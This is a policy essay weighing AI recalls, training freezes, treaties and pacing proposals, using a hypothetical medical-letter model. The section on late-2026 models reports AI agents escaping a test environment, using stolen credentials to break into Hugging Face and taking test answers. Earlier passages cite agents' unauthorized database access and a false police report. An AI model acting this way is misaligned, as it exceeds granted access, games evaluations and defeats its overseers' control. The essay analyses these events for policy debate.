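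Suppose one in 50 of Marlin's draft letters contains an invented detail, and the doctors who check the drafts catch nine out of ten of these errors. Then one letter in 500 goes out with an invented detail. If doctors who write their own letters make an equally serious mistake in one letter in 300, the hospital is safer with Marlin, but if they do so in only one in 1,000, it is safer without it. If the doctors checking the drafts get used to good ones and catch only half the errors, one letter in 100 goes out wrong, and the hospital is safer without Marlin in both cases. The same fault rate can therefore justify keeping the model in one hospital and removing it from another.

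The critics' answer is strongest on whether users can check the output. A doctor can compare the letter with the patient's notes, but a patient who asks Marlin about a rash can't check the answer because she doesn't know what the rash is. Halden can't easily tell whether a user is a doctor or a patient, so a rule that permits one and forbids the other would be hard to apply. Halden also can't test uses that nobody has thought of yet. A critic can fairly say that a company that sells a product for every use has shown it to be safe for almost none of them.

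If legislators took that seriously, they could copy the rules for medicines. Halden would withdraw Marlin from general sale and bring it back one use at a time, with evidence for each. Halden could probably afford a trial for discharge letters. Nobody would pay for a trial of birthday poems or menu translations, so legislators would have to exempt harmless uses, and people would soon argue over which ones were harmless. Still, this is the most workable version of the recall, because companies would bear the burden of proof for uses where a mistake can hurt someone, and they would know what they had to prove.

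No trial of Marlin's letters could satisfy people who think the product is unjust. American customs officers can seize goods made with forced labor, however safe the goods are, because the wrong lies in how they were made. Critics who object to unpaid creative work or to the data centers themselves are making the same kind of argument.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They were the long-established consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Seven weeks earlier, the alliance's Brendan Steinhauser had found the Sanders-Casar bill too drastic.

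Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) borrows heavily from product safety. It begins with what existing agents have allegedly done, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the executives. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The shareholder warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from later lawsuits. The incidents are stronger evidence, though they show failures of control, not a coming extinction.

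California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in most kinds of thinking;
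- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means roughly a harm to a community's health or its use of property. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint, and made them pay toward removing it from old houses. That precedent helps the plaintiffs show that a lawful product can be a nuisance. It helps less with the remedy, because the court dealt with a hazard already on people's walls, not with products yet to be made.

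Private plaintiffs can use the law only if they have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so the groups may well be allowed to proceed. But diverted staff time is a modest injury compared with the effect of an order halting the main business of several of the world's largest companies.

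The plaintiffs want the court to bar each developer from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)). They don't ask for a recall, although three of the five practices concern deployed systems. If Halden were a defendant, it could keep selling Marlin but would have to stop work on Marlin 2. The judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means. A version of Marlin that made fewer mistakes about drug doses would be safer, but arguably also more capable, so a strict order could forbid a repair that a product regulator would demand.

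Pascal Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control failures persuasive but the case for the injunction much harder to make. He objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it, and notes that people use aircraft and medicines without complete certainty about either. But aircraft makers and drugmakers need a regulator's approval before they sell anything, so his comparison is as good a reason to require approval for AI as it is to reject a ban.

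By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026), published four days later, described no further step in the case.

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, is closer to an ordinary complaint about a harmful product. The state accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, giving information to school shooters, offering guidance on self-harm and addicting young users. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants the court to stop those practices within the state, which OpenAI might do by changing ChatGPT rather than withdrawing it. In September, Florida went further and asked for an order stopping OpenAI's work on new models unless outsiders supervised it. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. After the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards,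 according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued the company in October over similar harms. They want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

Some users have instead sued AI companies for agreeing to slow down together. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that people in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition through this public agreement. If the plaintiffs win, the companies may need a court order or an act of Congress before they can coordinate even a voluntary pause.

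## Stopping new models while keeping existing ones

If the four nonprofits win their November lawsuit, Halden can keep selling Marlin but can't finish Marlin 2. Many people who fear superintelligence would accept the same arrangement. They think the gravest danger comes from models nobody has built yet, so they see no need to take a working product away from a hospital. Their position would disrupt little for today's users, but it assumes that people can safely keep running existing models, which was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now.

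### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 public figures and AI experts had signed by the day of its release, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, soon reported over 50,000 signatures.

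The signatories agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser, Susan Rice, both signed. People Matters reported that Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, did not sign this one.

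The statement doesn't affect Marlin, and it would affect Marlin 2 only if that model could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Several signatories said they wanted more AI tools for medicine and science. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the statement was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. "Prohibition" is a strong word for such a demand, but a prohibition that ends once certain conditions are met works rather like a licensing rule that nobody can yet satisfy.

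The signatories don't say how many scientists make a consensus, which country's public has to agree, or who decides whether the two conditions are met. The relevant figure from the institute's own US poll is the 64 percent of people who opposed building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Five percent supported the present unregulated development, and from this Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since someone can reject unregulated development and still want the United States to build superintelligence first.

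The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a show of consensus motivates people to work out the details. Both have a point. A regulator couldn't enforce the statement as written, because nobody can tell before a training run whether the model will outperform every human. A law would have to limit something inspectors can measure in advance.

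### A limit on training

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would limit the amount of computation used to train a model. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until people can develop it safely. They would rather have limited what models can do, but they know of no reliable way to predict a model's abilities before someone trains it. The treaty would therefore ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

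To get approval for a training run, a developer would give the treaty's technical body its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the total computation. The American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing. The technical body could stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behavior.

The table shows how these rules would apply to training some well-known models from scratch. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3, and Meta published the one for Llama 3.1. For Llama 2, the figure is 6 × 70 billion weights × 2 trillion training tokens.

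| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 8 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited; 4 times the limit |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited; 5 times the limit |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited; 38 times the limit |

The limit is low even by the standards of 2025. People could go on using the three models over the limit, which anyone can download, but nobody could train another of the same size. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what once took 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty that took three years to negotiate would therefore permit new models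 roughly as capable as a 2025 model of Marlin's size.

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. That treaty resembles a freeze, since both countries kept the warheads they had. Campaigners who want governments to destroy existing models could cite the two treaties that Scher and colleagues use as precedents for a limit below the current maximum. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

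Existing models could also become more capable during a freeze on training. The draft's list of methods for creating frontier models leaves out those that don't change the weights, such as better prompts. Halden could give Marlin new tools or let it reason longer about each problem, and the model might become much more useful, or more dangerous, without further training.

### Whether the models of late 2026 are safe to keep running

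The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", but they say governments must control inference as well as training once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. They say the same of a model that can automate a substantial part of AI development, because it could find more efficient methods and so make up for the limits on hardware. They wrote this about the models of 2025, and they warned that controls on inference would be more invasive.

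The best evidence that the strongest models now meet the condition is the break-in at Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the agents ran on two OpenAI models. One was an unreleased research prototype, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The agents got out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's working systems and take the answers to the test they had been given. Several outside safety experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" tier in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development. OpenAI has not confirmed that it did. The company deactivated and encrypted the prototype, but a freeze would leave GPT-5.6 Sol in use.

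The US government has already treated some models as too dangerous for unrestricted use. It made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. It also kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service for several weeks before access resumed.

Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code it added to its codebase. If this automation doubled the pace at which training methods improve, the computation needed for a given ability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. An ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would then fall within the treaty's limit in about one year instead of two.

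One argument against stopping new models is that what the agents did was far from a catastrophe. They stole some test answers, which is a serious crime when a person does it, but Hugging Face detected and contained them without OpenAI's help. Another is that writing most of the code isn't the same as doing most of the research. If Anthropic's researchers used to spend 40 percent of their time programming and Claude reduced that to nothing, they would work about 1.7 times as fast, because choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and judging the results would still take as long as before.

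The answer also varies by model. Nobody has shown that GPT-3 or Llama 2 meets either part of the condition. The strongest models of late 2026 probably don't meet the first part, since nothing they have done comes close to a catastrophe. They may well meet the second, because even a 1.7-fold speed-up would count as a substantial part of AI development by most people's standards. A government that adopted the draft today would therefore need to restrict the use of these models for AI research, or withdraw them if it couldn't. The hospital could keep using its model for discharge letters if the government only restricted research use, but not if it withdrew the model.

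### The British bill

A bill now before the British parliament includes a restriction of this kind. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by neutralizing or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would make it a crime to develop one intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have to order the destruction of the system's weights.

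The definition would not cover Marlin unless it could defeat the British state, but Halden could face legal trouble over Marlin 2 long before it reached that point. Ministers would have to list certain "precursor skills", including the ability to hack computers, manipulate people or acquire money without real human direction. If Halden's work made a model materially better at one of these, a court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Even if Halden only wanted Marlin 2 to be a better programmer, a model that is better at finding bugs is usually better at exploiting them, so ordinary progress could trigger the presumption.

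The draft also bans automated AI research, with the same penalties. A researcher who set Marlin to design and train new networks on its own could go to prison for life, but one who approved each stage in advance would not be breaking this rule. The hospital's use of Marlin would remain legal. Investigators would still have trouble telling whether a researcher had read what they approved.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gives 13 November as the date of the bill's next debate. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support it but is exploring narrower measures on national security. Without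 that support the bill has little chance, since members' own bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's AI safeguards in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026.

A purely British ban would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Britain has fewer leading laboratories, and their owners could move the work abroad. The bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, and that duty probably matters more than the criminal offenses.

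### A moratorium that includes existing models

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society groups and experts called for a global moratorium on "frontier AI", according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They asked for much more than the freeze that the word "moratorium" suggests. In the full text, included in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), they tell companies to cease the "development, deployment and sale" of frontier models immediately and ask investors to stop financing them.

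The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to people. They set no limit in FLOP, and the harms they list include mass fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. Marlin could easily qualify, in which case Halden would have to withdraw it as well as stop work on Marlin 2, and the hospital would lose the service. The demand to governments is slightly weaker. It covers development, financing and sale but not deployment, so read literally, it would let a company keep offering a chatbot for free.

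The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify models before release, including the means to contain them and shut them down.
- Companies disclose their spending on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies must prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and their executives can face criminal liability if they don't.
- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as runaway self-improvement.
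- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

An official could check most of these more easily than "broad scientific consensus". But the certificates would depend on internationally agreed standards, which could take years to negotiate, and Marlin would be unavailable in the meantime. Even after Marlin returned, the hospital would have to satisfy the new controls on health care. The signatories' comparison with the stricter rules for medicines and aircraft is a good reason to introduce certification, but it doesn't show that every existing model should be withdrawn while governments write the rules.

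### Slowing down instead of stopping

AI companies and their employees have proposed something milder than a freeze. In July 2026, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, counted more than 1,100 signatories, and Nolan counted more than 1,200 within a day. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

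The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so Halden could sign the letter and keep training Marlin 2. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want the option of slowing down later, with someone neutral to verify that their competitors are doing the same.

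Amodei's September call for a coordinated slowdown went further, and Musk and Altman publicly supported it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit permanent evaluators, and would let the government block a dangerous training run. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

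The waiting period would delay Halden by less than its full length, because while Marlin 2 waited, Halden's researchers could go on designing Marlin 3 with help from the original Marlin. They would lose only the extra speed that Marlin 2 could have given them. The main benefit would be time for evaluators to find problems before a flawed model influenced its successor. The power to block training could have a much larger effect, depending on how willing officials were to use it.

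OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on ability instead. The Next Web reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

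perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, so a limit would presumably be a minimum that no model could go below without new safeguards.

One advantage of perplexity over FLOP is that it would register an improvement that came from a better method rather than a bigger computer. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects a perplexity limit to push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Halden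 could make Marlin a far better hacker that way without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so the limit would miss one of the abilities people are most worried about.

Under all these plans, companies could keep selling their current models and eventually build stronger ones. World leaders at the UN had also called for pacing and coordination in September. Aguirre (2026), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed those calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but said the urgency required practical solutions.

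### Objections to a freeze

People who care most about present harms think a freeze protects the wrong thing, because if the insurer uses Marlin to turn down valid claims, it can keep doing so throughout the freeze. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) as company leaders were calling for a slowdown. In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, accepted that the technology is dangerous but demanded regulation that holds the companies accountable for harm they have already done.

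A freeze could make some of these harms worse. Suppose Halden uses half its chips for training and half for serving customers. Once training stops, it can switch the idle chips to Marlin and serve up to twice as many requests, probably at a lower price. More hospitals and more fraudsters could then afford the service. Supporters of a freeze can reply that governments could regulate these uses at the same time, and Scher and colleagues expect their halt to give world leaders time to deal with misuse and unemployment. But the freeze itself would not help a patient whose claim the insurer has just refused.

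The opposite objection is that a freeze gives up the benefits of better models. Scher and colleagues concede this, along with costs to industry and financial markets and the loss of America's lead in AI. How much it matters depends heavily on how long the freeze lasts. Suppose each year of normal progress would have added *b* dollars to the annual benefits of AI. After *T* years, the total loss is about

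*b* × *T*² ÷ 2.

If *b* is $100 billion, a two-year freeze costs $200 billion and a twenty-year freeze costs $20 trillion. The longer freeze costs a hundred times as much, though it lasts only ten times as long, because users fall further behind what they could have had each year.

This is awkward for Scher and colleagues, who think the halt may have to last for decades. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They answer that the world can still get most of the benefits later if it waits, but can't recover from extinction. That argument is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but much less so for someone with a disease that a better model might have helped to cure in time. The draft's exemption for medical technology would reduce this harm.

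## The case for continued use and development

People who want neither a shutdown nor a freeze often start with patients like that one. They also argue that ordinary rules and better defenses can handle AI's harms, that rival countries won't stop, and that people who protect computer networks need tools as good as the attackers'. Some of these arguments support keeping Marlin in use, and others support only building Marlin 2.

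### People who can't wait

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders-Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro says more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He wants safety work to continue alongside development and calls many of the worst risks "speculative", but the benefits of models nobody has built yet are speculative too. Castro also says AI's benefits are "already tangible", but those come from existing models, most of which the bill would probably leave in service.

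The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of losing control of AI, has tried to calculate how long a delay would be worthwhile. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse aging.

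His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability *x*. It still raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

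Most supporters of a freeze don't want to wait forever, so Bostrom's second model is more relevant to them. In it, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6 percent. A world that starts with a 20 percent risk of extinction should therefore wait only eight months.

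That answer depends heavily on the inputs. The first row of the table gives Bostrom's own results, and the other rows show what his formula gives with different numbers.

| Assumption | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
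| 0.8% of people die each year, not 2.5% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 1% | 29 years | 38 years |

The third row corrects a simplification in Bostrom's model, which gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the people alive. Most people now living will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a delay of a few years than his model implies. By a simple count of lives, a one-year delay is worth it for people alive today if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points.

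Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In the last row, the aim is instead to keep humanity going, so individual deaths drop out of the formula and only other threats of extinction matter. The row uses a risk of 0.1 percent a year from these threats, on the assumption that superintelligence would end them. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be right on this view. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

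Other assumptions matter less or can either lengthen or shorten the wait. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait disappears. Without discounting, if safety research achieved nothing, the basic model would favor an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone, because waiting would not reduce that risk.

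Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a more elaborate model. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. In this model, even a much lower death rate usually lengthens the pause only moderately. But the plan requires a laboratory that can hold the system securely during the pause, because a superintelligence that escaped would make the decision about release irrelevant. OpenAI failed to contain the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

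In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and use up the public's patience, or exempt the military and shift the work there. Chips and methods might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent. A research halt would reduce the danger of a sudden advance, but a stricter halt may be harder to end.

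This calculation concerns Marlin 2 and its successors. Marlin affects it mainly if Marlin helps researchers find treatments, which can strengthen the case for a longer freeze. Bostrom gives the example of a world where people are confident that medicine, without superintelligence, will cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Most people could then expect to live long enough to wait 50 years for a much safer launch.

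### Rules on use and stronger defenses

Superintelligence would help Bostrom's patients only if it worked quickly once it arrived. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who criticized the 2023 pause letter, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think that very unlikely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

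"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a better model from turning it into useful products and from getting people to adopt them. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. After failures like that, hospitals are careful about the next tool, and regulators get time to write rules.

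Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers can't make a model safe from misuse, because harm depends on facts the model doesn't have. If someone asks Marlin for a persuasive email, Halden can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing whether the criminal used Marlin, another model or none. Similarly, suppliers can screen orders for dangerous biological materials. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience. It would leave Marlin and Marlin 2 alone and protect the people and systems that someone might use them to attack.

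In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience over nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. One leaked file of weights or one cheaper training method could defeat a nonproliferation policy, and a society that had relied on it would have few other protections. They prefer measures that help whether or not superintelligence is coming, such as incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. Some of their other proposals involve a trade-off. They admit that spreading open-weight models would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

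Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because it restrains only cautious people. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. An AI company that uses its own models for research hardly has to wait either. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued in 2025 that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important ones, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access.

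The view that AI is a normal technology also has a time limit. Its proponents issued a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) says that AI is mostly a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence appears. A supporter of a freeze could agree, and say that the purpose of a freeze is to stop before that point.

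Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about the near future in their 2026 essay than in the original. They accept that AI may upset the balance between attack and defense, as the first internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also concede that governments have done little about resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They still oppose what they call extraordinary intervention, which has three features: a government acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process. An act of Congress that froze training would have the first two, and the government's June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 arguably had all three.

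Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical objection is that restrictions gain only a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up. A few months can matter, but suppose a hospital needs three years to replace insecure equipment that open-weight models will be able to exploit in six months. The hospital would be exposed for two and a half years, and restricting one closed model would hardly change that. A worldwide freeze would also stop the developers of open-weight models, and could give the hospital the whole three years. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody could enforce such a freeze without extreme measures. If they are right, building resilience may well take too long, but no other approach would work in time either.

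### Rivals who keep going

Castro's other objection to the Sanders-Casar bill is that China wouldn't stop, so an American ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage without reducing the technology's dangers.

The Trump administration also treats superintelligence as a race and has shown little interest in a general system for approving models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an influential adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wants product liability to discipline the companies. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and "becoming a panic".

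These positions are not very consistent with each other. If slower American development gives China the lead, it does so whether Congress orders the slowdown or Anthropic chooses it. The administration has also used the kind of power that Sacks doesn't want to make routine, by blocking or delaying individual models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Liability is a poor deterrent to the worst outcomes, because an extinction would leave nobody to sue and no court can make a company pay more than it has.

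The rivalry argument is a good reason for a country not to stop alone, and an even better reason to seek a treaty. Suppose an American superintelligence would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, a Chinese one would carry a 30 percent risk, and only the first one built would affect the outcome. If the United States stops and China doesn't, the risk rises from 20 percent to 30. If both stop, it falls close to zero for as long as they keep to the agreement. If the Chinese system would be no more dangerous than the American one, an American win wouldn't improve anyone's chance of survival. A government might still care a great deal about who wins if it expects the winner to be able to control the system.

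People on both sides of the debate accept part of this argument. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause on similar terms. Bostrom, who is wary of long bans, can imagine the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centers are idle. Such a suspension would depend on verification, but his view shows that someone can take the rivalry seriously without concluding that America must race.

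Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition generally pushes countries to neglect AI safety. When a country adopts unsafe AI in its hospitals or power plants, its own citizens suffer most of the accidents, so it has a reason to regulate. They point out that nuclear weapons produced an arms race but nuclear power didn't. Superintelligence is different because an accident in one country could kill people in all of them. A government that expects most of the gains and only part of the harm may take a risk that is bad for the world, and a treaty would have to change that incentive.

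The argument about the race applies mostly to Marlin 2, since Halden already has Marlin. Rivalry is a reason to keep Marlin only if the government wants to withdraw it. If Marlin were withdrawn, the hospital could download a Chinese open-weight model instead, and American regulators would have even less control over what it used. A freeze that left Marlin in service would avoid this problem.

### Tools for defenders

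The US government unintentionally tested this argument in June 2026, when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026) against the decision. Nearly 150 security leaders signed within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The order followed research in which people asked the model whether code was insecure. The signatories replied that a model must be able to answer that question to write secure code. One security executive told SC Media, in *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* (2026), that defenders are bound by policy while "attackers are not".

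Unlike most arguments against a freeze, this one is about models already in use. Its weakness is that the signatories complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, but also said that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and even the Chinese model Kimi could reproduce the research behind the order. If those models are nearly as good, defenders lost little when Fable was withdrawn. The argument is much stronger against withdrawing every leading American model at once, because defenders who obeyed the law would then have to use weaker models while attackers kept their copies of Kimi.

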